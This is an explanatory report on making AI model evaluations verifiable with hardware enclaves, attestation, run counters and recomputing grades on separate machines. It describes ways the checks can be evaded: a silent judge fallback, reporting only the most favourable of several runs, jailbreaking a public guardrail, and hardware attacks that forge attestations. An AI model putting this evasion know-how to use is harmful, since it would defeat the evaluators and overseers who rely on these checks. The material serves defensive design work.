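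A silent fallback is easier to miss because it may start as a sensible feature, such as switching to a smaller model whenever the main judge runs out of memory. Suppose this happens on 60 of the 400 answers, and 42 of those 60 are wrong. If the main judge has a specificity of 0.90 and the smaller one 0.60, with equal sensitivity, the smaller one will wrongly pass about 13 more answers than the main judge would have. The raw score rises by about 3 points, even though the agreed judge was in the enclave throughout.

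A list of the files in an enclave doesn't prove which judge graded the answers. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes this limitation in Cocos AI, a platform whose attestation can include a manifest of the datasets and algorithms in a joint computation. The manifest identifies the components but doesn't determine how data moves between them. The agreed judge could therefore go unused while another program produced the grades. To prevent this, the code should stop with an error if the agreed judge can't grade an answer. It should also attach the judge's hash to every grade and count the matching grades in the record.

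### Running the test until the score looks right

Even if every run is perfectly attested, the reported score can mislead if one party chose it from several runs. Suppose the judge always passes 144 of the answers and passes each of another 40 half the time, at random. On average it passes 164, so the owner should have to add the extra safeguards. A single run has about an 8% chance of ending below 160. If the owner can run the test ten times and report only the lowest score, the chance rises to about 55%.

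The party that hosts a PySyft enclave could stop a run by switching the enclave off, then blame a crash. This helps the host cheat only if it learns the score before the other party does. The program should release the record to both parties at the same time, or publish it before either party sees it.

A run counter makes the restarts visible. The enclave can't keep the counter itself, because its memory disappears when it stops. A counter on the host's disk isn't safe either, since the host could restore an old copy of the file. The parties can instead use a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to delete old ones:

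1. Before the test, both parties sign a test number and register it in the log.
2. Whenever an enclave starts the test, it adds an entry with the test number and the next run number.
3. The measured program won't begin until the log returns a signed receipt for that entry.
4. At the end, the program adds the result record under the same run number.

If run 2 has a result but run 1 doesn't, anyone can see that run 1 stopped early and ask why. The test number has to stay the same even if a party makes a new commitment to its files. Otherwise, that party could reset the counter by choosing a new random value.

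The parties should also make repeating the test less useful. The grading specification could state that the first completed run counts, and fix the judge's random seed. With the same answers and hardware, a second run should then produce nearly the same grades. The program must also block repeat grading of the same answers within one launch, since the log counts only launches. *Attestable Audits* publishes its results to a log of this kind, but its protocols omit protection against replayed messages, which the paper acknowledges a real system would need.

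### What the working systems have attested

*Attestable Audits* gives the fullest published account of a test that follows most of these steps. Its prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The enclave couldn't use a GPU, so the researchers compressed the model to four bits per weight and ran it on CPU cores. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered news summarisation, multiple-choice questions, and responses to toxic messages.

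The compressed model answered 51.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly in the enclave, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on a GPU. The compressed model also scored only 48.6% to 52.6% on ordinary machines, so most of that loss comes from differences in precision and settings.

The design can also prove where a compressed copy came from. An enclave takes in the full model, compresses it and signs a statement containing the hashes of both versions. If one party wants to keep the judge secret, the other could use this statement to confirm that the smaller judge came from the committed original without seeing either model.

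No language model graded answers in the prototype. The multiple-choice questions needed only matching, a similarity measure scored the summaries, and a small classifier, DistilBERT, identified toxic replies. The attestation covers the tested model, the audit code and the audit data. The audit bundle could include a judge, and the bundle's hash would then cover it. But because the rest of the bundle is secret, an outsider would need a separate hash of the judge to recognise it.

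*Cove* (2026) aims to make it unnecessary to design a new protocol for every kind of audit. It provides attested computations that several parties can reuse and combine into longer workflows without establishing a new chain of trust each time. Its three applications are a benchmark with secret data, a service that proves its model has passed a capability test, and two parties verifying each other's capabilities. The open-source implementation uses Intel's TDX enclaves through dstack, and the paper demonstrates the secret benchmark from start to finish.

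Such a chain could give an outsider evidence that the published error rates belong to the judge that produced the score. One enclave would run the judge on the calibration set and sign a statement containing its manifest hash, sensitivity and specificity. A second would use the same judge for the real test and include a link to the first statement. The parties could reuse the first statement in later tests, provided its error rates still held for the new model's answers.

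| System | What the attestation covered | Who or what graded |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial with GPT-2 | The enclave's software | Nobody, because the trial only generated answers |
| August 2026 pilot with Gemini | The enclave's software | AVERI's staff in its test |
| *Attestable Audits* | The software, tested model, audit code and data | Fixed rules, a similarity measure and a small classifier |
| *Cove* | A benchmark with secret data | Its abstract names no judge model |
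| *EXIA* | The software and every later input | Nothing, because its experiments weren't evaluations |
| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* | The processor and GPU environment | Qwen3-8B supervised other models but didn't grade exams |

The last system comes closest to running a judge. Its implementation uses Intel's software to attest the processor and NVIDIA's online service to attest the H100. *Attestable Audits* does more to identify a judge than that system does, because its signed statements include hashes of files that arrive after launch. To attest a judge, two parties would need both systems' features and a run counter.

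### What confidential computing costs

In the *Attestable Audits* prototype, producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor that isn't running an enclave. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second and the GPU produced 202. A judge writing 100 tokens for each of 400 answers would take about six hours in the enclave and just over three minutes on the GPU.

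Most of that overhead came from running without a GPU, and newer GPUs support enclaves themselves. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model requests on H100-generation GPUs. The slowdown was close to zero for larger models and longer texts.

Larger models need several GPUs. *Attestable Audits* listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limitation in 2025, but Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has since run GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200s in confidential mode. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, written for Tinfoil, whose service Pour Demain used. GLM-5.1 ran 6.7% slower than without confidential computing. With tools attached to record the model's internal activity, the slowdown was 33.4%.

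The tools caused little of the extra delay. The processor normally sends the GPU hundreds of instructions for every token. To save time, vLLM records the instructions once and has the GPU replay them. The inspection tools don't work during a replay, so the processor has to send every instruction individually, and confidential computing makes each exchange slower. When vLLM was tested with replays switched off and no inspection tools, the slowdown was still 33.1%. A judge that only reads answers and returns grades can use replays, so 6.7% is the more relevant figure for grading.

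An evaluator may still want to inspect the tested model's internals as well as grade its answers, for instance to find hidden abilities. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave for this that limits what the inspection tools can export. It describes the underlying confidential computing as ready for production, and its own inspection layer as a design that still needs to be built and tested. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, Pour Demain has already demonstrated both access controls for this kind of evaluation and inspection tools running in an enclave.

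Results for NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation vary more. NVIDIA reports minimal slowdown in its own tests with Qwen 3.5. Phala, the company behind the cloud service that *Cove* used, measured losses on a B300 of 13% to 22% for models that use all their weights for every token, and up to 25% for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. As recently as June 2026, before publishing its own measurements, Tinfoil had found no public ones for Blackwell.

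Phala traces the loss to the encrypted connection between the CPU and the GPU, since the GPU's own calculations run at full speed. A faster GPU spends less time calculating, so the connection takes up a larger share of the total time. The same software lost about 10% on the slower RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the B300. *The Serialized Bridge*, Phala's paper, reports that software changes cut losses from 13–27% to single digits.

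For a test with 400 answers, these losses are small. If grading normally took ten minutes, a 25% loss of speed would increase that to about 13. Loading the judge could add more time. With the standard loading software, Phala needed 287 seconds to load gpt-oss-120b on a B300 in confidential mode, although the hardware could move the same data in well under a minute. Parties who use several judges, or who restart the enclave for each one, would face that delay every time.

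## What each party must still trust

Attestation can establish which judge graded the 400 answers, but not whether it graded them well. A judge that passed every answer would still have a valid manifest hash, and the enclave would sign its score of 100%.

### A safety check that ran but didn't work

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with guardrails, programs that check an AI agent's messages for unsafe or false content. A developer may claim that its online agent uses a well-known guardrail, but users can't see whether the guardrail runs. In their system, the developer loads a private agent into an enclave where a public program sends every message through the guardrail. For each reply, the hardware signs a statement containing the public program's measurement and a hash of the user's message and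 the reply. This lets users verify that the guardrail ran while the agent's workings stay private.

The researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in enclaves on Amazon's cloud. They changed the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the reply in another 100, and verification detected every change. The enclave made the guardrails and the agent's replies 25% to 38% slower, depending on the task. The paper reports an average of 34%, although its four listed delays average about 30%. Each signed statement took another tenth of a second.

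One of the two guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content and wrongly flagged 11% of safe content. If a judge passed 54% of correct answers and 11% of wrong ones, a tested model with a true pass rate of 44% would score about 30%. The owner would avoid the extra safeguards, and every attestation check would still succeed.

Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious developer can also jailbreak the guardrail. The guardrail has to be public so that users can recognise it, but this lets the developer test jailbreaks against it, much as a model owner can study a public judge offline. A financial news agent could therefore show valid proof that the guardrail ran and still give false advice. They conclude that nobody should advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

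The experiment also left part of the guardrail outside the enclave. The attested program sent text to Llama Guard through an online service, so users had to trust that service to run the right model.

### What remains to be trusted

| What the parties rely on | Why it matters to the evaluator | Why it matters to the owner | How the choice of judge affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker and its signing keys | A forged attestation could expose the questions or hide a false score | A forged attestation could expose the weights or hide a false score | Both parties can recompute a public judge's grades on other chips |
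| Host of the machine | The host could tamper with the hardware | The same | A secret judge gives the host one more secret to steal |
| Firmware | A fault could expose the questions | A fault could expose the weights | As with the host |
| Reviewers of the code | They may miss a way for reference answers to get out | They may miss a way for weights to get out | Outsiders can also review the code and settings of a public judge |
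| The judge's maker | The owner's judge or a public one may have a hidden bias | The evaluator's judge or a public one may have a hidden bias | Each party has to trust any judge it didn't make |
| Human grades in the calibration set | The owner's experts may be too strict | The evaluator's experts may be too lenient | The owner has the most trouble checking a judge that the evaluator supplies |
| The other side's inputs | The owner may upload a different model from the one it will release | The questions or reference answers may be unfair | Either party can study a public judge in advance |

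The human grades row applies to the laboratory test. In a test of safety or quality, the two parties' worries would be reversed.

### The chip maker, the host and the firmware

Every attestation depends on keys that the chip maker controls. The maker puts a secret key in each chip and certifies it, and the chip uses that key to authenticate its signed statements. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone who obtained such a key, or could certify a new one, could sign a valid statement about any software without having the chip. That person could forge a result record for the laboratory test, or make an ordinary computer look like the agreed enclave, in which case both parties would send it the keys to their secrets.

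Three attacks published in 2025 showed that people with physical access to a server can defeat its enclaves.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which uses a device that costs less than 50 euros and requires limited access to the server's motherboard. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, then extended it to servers with newer memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reports that the extended attack needs less than $1,000 of equipment, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for this kind of attack. The attacker must also control the server's operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the extended attack as taking three minutes and defeating the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA.

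TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for attestation. The team extracted keys from fully updated Intel machines that Intel's own checks classed as trusted, and could use those keys to sign false statements. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, which let them run AI workloads without any enclave protection. The attack broke the guarantees of applications that rely on dstack, the platform *Cove* uses for its secret benchmark.

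In 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published two attacks on AMD's enclaves that a malicious host can carry out in software. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, lets the host read and change an enclave's memory and forge its attestation. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time and needed no physical access. *BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, makes AMD's security processor write data the attacker chose.

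| Attack | Access needed | Guarantee that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical access to the motherboard | Secrecy and integrity of the enclave's memory |
| WireTap, 2025 | Physical access to the memory | Secrecy, including the secrecy of attestation keys |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Physical access to the memory and control of the operating system | Secrecy and attestation |
| FABRICKED, 2026 | Control of the host's software | Secrecy, integrity and attestation |
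| BREAKFAST, 2026 | Control of the host's software | Integrity of the security processor's work |

Firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware, can also undermine an enclave. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, Google found a weakness in February 2025 in how AMD processors check updates to their microcode, the code that controls their basic operations. An attacker could use this weakness to load malicious microcode. The timeline also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights, which the owner wants the enclave to protect.

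An attestation includes firmware versions as well as the measurement. Gloria Z advises treating older versions as insecure as soon as someone discovers and fixes a flaw. The grading specification should therefore set a minimum version, and each party should check for new security notices on the day of the test.

### The makers' replies

Intel and AMD both responded to the 2025 attacks by pointing to the published limits of their products. Intel said its memory encryption was not designed to stop WireTap or Battering RAM, and that it would not list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It recommended an extra integrity feature on newer processors to protect against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's position did not change after *TEE.fail* (2025).

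AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to another report about attackers with access to a motherboard.

A quick fix is unlikely. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers confirmed that software and firmware updates can't fix Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel also can't change the memory encryption of its current processors with an update.

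The makers fairly point out that they never promised to stop someone who can open the server. But the parties must still trust whoever controls the building, even though many buyers choose enclaves to avoid having to trust the operator. The makers also exclude some software attacks. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* classes as out of scope several software-only ways for a malicious host to infer secrets from an enclave's use of shared resources.

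Intel advises users to find out how well the machines they rely on are physically protected, and says that owners can identify which machines are theirs during attestation. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying a machine's location or accepting only specific processors in secure places. An evaluation's grading specification could name the data centre and list the approved processors. This would stop a party from running the test on a server in its own office with a key stolen from an unlisted processor, but it wouldn't help if the attacker worked in the approved data centre.

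### The code, the grades and the inputs

The parties must also trust whoever reviews the code. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's enclave design in which Trail of Bits, a security company, identified incomplete measurements as a major source of weaknesses. The program that hashes the judge also needs review, because a careless method could give two different models the same hash even if the hash function itself is secure. This might happen if the owner of a secret judge asked to leave details that revealed its architecture out of the hash.

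If the parties can't build identical copies of the software themselves, they can have a build service produce it and sign a statement of which source code it used. They then have to trust the service as well.

With a public judge, neither party could have planted a bias in the weights, but both have to trust the company that made it.

Attestation can't verify the human grades in the calibration set, and correcting a score only brings it closer to the one the experts would give. Suppose the tested model gets 148 of the 400 answers right, or 37%. If the experts wrongly accept 5% of the other 252, they will accept about 161 answers in total. The corrected score will be about 40%, whichever judge the parties use, and the owner will have to add the extra safeguards. Experts from both sides should therefore grade some of the same answers independently.

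The other side's inputs can be unfair or endanger the software even if their hashes match. Jin and colleagues warn that a private agent could bypass the guardrail if a flaw in the public program let it run commands. They suggest accepting only text from the developer, never executable code. A model owner can't always follow this advice, since its model may need its own inference code. It is safer to run that code in a separate part of the enclave, where it can't reach the judge or the program that records the grades.

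### Two companies and two rival states

An AI company and an evaluator may be able to accept these weaknesses if both already keep confidential data with the same cloud provider and the provider has no stake in the score. The provider's employees could in theory attack the server, but the provider has guards and cameras, and it has a reputation to protect. Jin and colleagues likewise trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the keys.

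The provider shouldn't have close ties to either party. In the August 2026 pilot, Google's services signed and verified the attestation for a test of Google DeepMind's model, so the evaluators had to trust the model owner's parent company for that step. A provider with no financial interest in the model would be more convincing if a result would require expensive safeguards.

Two rival states can't rely on a shared provider in the same way. If the United States and China wanted to test each other's models, each might suspect the other of opening the servers, pressuring a chip maker for its keys or adding a hidden fault during manufacturing. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. A chip from a third country might help, but both states would still have to believe its maker could resist the other's intelligence services.

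Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that rivals can establish trust in chips by inspecting them. Researchers have built hidden faults into chips that are almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips, which are far less complex than a processor that can run a language model.

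### A cautious case for enclaves

Gloria Z, who wrote the assessment in June 2026 during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, is more hopeful about enclaves, but finds today's protection unacceptable for a treaty between states. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil have designed AI services that use enclaves to keep users' data private, even from the companies. They therefore have a commercial reason to fix many of the faults that also worry governments. But they would gain little from defending against a hostile state, so the market alone may not make enclaves secure enough for a treaty.

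The assessment sorts the problems by how hard they are to solve. Continued testing can reduce software bugs, incomplete measurements and many known attacks. Reproducible software and open chip designs also look achievable, but they require money and cooperation. There is no settled solution to the need to trust the makers' root keys, or to the problem of showing that a state has declared all its computing. Gloria Z considers the opacity of hardware the biggest obstacle and recommends open designs, several of which already exist for small security chips.

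Undeclared computing matters much less for a single evaluation. Even if every enclave in a data centre of 10,000 GPUs reports accurately, the operator could use 1% of the GPUs for something else. Gloria Z's rough estimate is that this 1% could reach the strict limit in MIRI's proposed treaty in about 100 days. Two parties who want to know how one judge graded 400 answers don't need to know what the data centre's other GPUs are doing.

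Some readers rejected the approach altogether in comments on the post. One argued that governments would turn privacy-preserving monitoring into ordinary surveillance. Another said that nothing good could be built on this kind of hardware, because companies have long used it to enforce copy protection and control users. These objections apply mainly to systems that monitor the public and carry less weight when two organisations choose to test one model. The second is still relevant, though, because users often can't inspect or change this hardware.

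A third reader thought the assessment had its priorities wrong. This reader argued that hardware is easier to audit than the Linux operating system because its design is much simpler, and that designers keep it simple partly because they can't update a finished chip. The reader also argued that the designs don't have to be public, since a law could require makers to show them to outside experts under a confidentiality agreement.

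Having auditors approve the processor's design could work well for two companies under the same legal system. It would help rival states less, because approving a design doesn't show that the factory built it faithfully. Processors can also receive microcode updates after they leave the factory, as AMD's 2025 flaw showed, so auditors would have to keep checking them.

### Recomputing the grades on separate machines

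If two states can't agree on a chip, each could check the result on a machine it trusts. Cankaya proposes this in a working draft for MIRI about monitoring entire data centres. Simple devices would record hashes of the data entering and leaving AI servers, and the state that owned the servers would keep the data. The other state would later choose hashes at random and ask for the matching data to be checked in a sealed room inside the same data centre.

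The room would contain at least three groups of machines, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. They would come from different supply chains and share as little hardware and software as possible. To fake a result, a cheater would have to compromise all three in the same way.

Adapted to the 400-question test, the procedure could work like this:

1. The system that runs the test gives both parties a hash of everything the judge read and wrote for each answer.
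2. The full transcripts go into the sealed room, where each side's machine has its own copy of the judge.
3. Each machine checks the transcripts against the hashes and grades the answers again.
4. The machines compare their results with each other and with the original grades.
5. If everything matches, the room releases the score. If anything differs, it releases no score and the parties investigate.

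Cankaya's system uses random samples because a data centre handles too many requests to check them all. If 300 random checks all succeed, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records are false. In the laboratory test, three machines could regrade everything, which would take 1,200 grades.

The machines in the room would see both parties' secrets, so the room has to control what leaves it. In Cankaya's design, passive glass splitters copy every output to both parties, and one-way links control what enters. These components contain no computing hardware, and both parties can inspect them. A compromised machine could still signal one bit by causing a disagreement, so the parties would need to limit how many failures they accept before investigating.

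If a state has no fast processor that it fully trusts, it could use an untrusted one for the heavy calculation and a small trusted machine to check the result. The trusted machine wouldn't reveal the original result, so the fast processor couldn't copy it. For a judge model, the check should cover its full written reply or its internal numbers, because a processor could guess a pass-or-fail verdict correctly half the time.

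The regrading also has to reproduce the original calculation exactly. Cankaya lists five things that affect rounding: the processor type, the weights in their exact format, the division of work among processors, the software versions and the batch size, which is how many requests the processor handles together. Only the batch size changes during a run, so the system has to log it. With this information, a different kind of machine can imitate the original processor's rounding. Cankaya demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model.

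A reader of the online draft argued that exact repetition would be a huge burden, since a single unpredictable component or software update could break it. Cankaya replied that running a finished model is usually repeatable under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this but maintained that training is much harder to repeat. Grading 400 answers involves no training, so it is the easier case.

Others worried that if honest systems often trigger false alarms, a cheater could blame a real warning on a technical fault. This risk is greatest when an AI inspector has to judge whether someone used a model for a forbidden purpose. Comparing two sets of grades leaves less room for argument, but a mismatch could still be an honest error. The parties should first run the whole procedure on practice questions to learn how often honest errors cause mismatches.

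### Why a public judge is easier to recompute

Each party can bring its own copy of a public judge to the sealed room without revealing anything, because the weights are already available to everyone.

Keeping the judge secret conflicts with recomputing its grades on both parties' machines, because whichever party supplies the judge must send its weights to the other's machine. The sealed room could hold those weights too, but a leak would then expose the judge as well as the test. Recomputing on several machines makes a false score harder to produce, because a cheater has to falsify the result on all of them, but it also makes secrets harder to protect, because a leak from any one machine can expose everything it holds.

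Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually remove this conflict. They let the party that runs a calculation convince another that it was correct without revealing the secret numbers. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens on a single A100 processor. At that speed, proving 400 one-word verdicts on texts of that length would take about 89 hours, though several processors could share the work. The proofs also don't yet reproduce ordinary processors' rounding exactly. Whoever produced them would have to see both the judge's weights and the transcripts, so an evaluator could keep its judge private only if it were allowed to read the owner's answers.

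Recomputing a public judge's grades checks only the grading. The machines would also have to run the tested model to confirm that it produced the answers, but its weights are secret.

The transcripts need protection even if the judge is public, because they contain the secret questions, the reference answers and everything the tested model wrote. Two companies could keep them encrypted after the test and let an auditor they both accept recompute the grades if someone disputes the score. Rival states would probably have to keep the transcripts in the guarded room and release only the score and whether the machines agreed.
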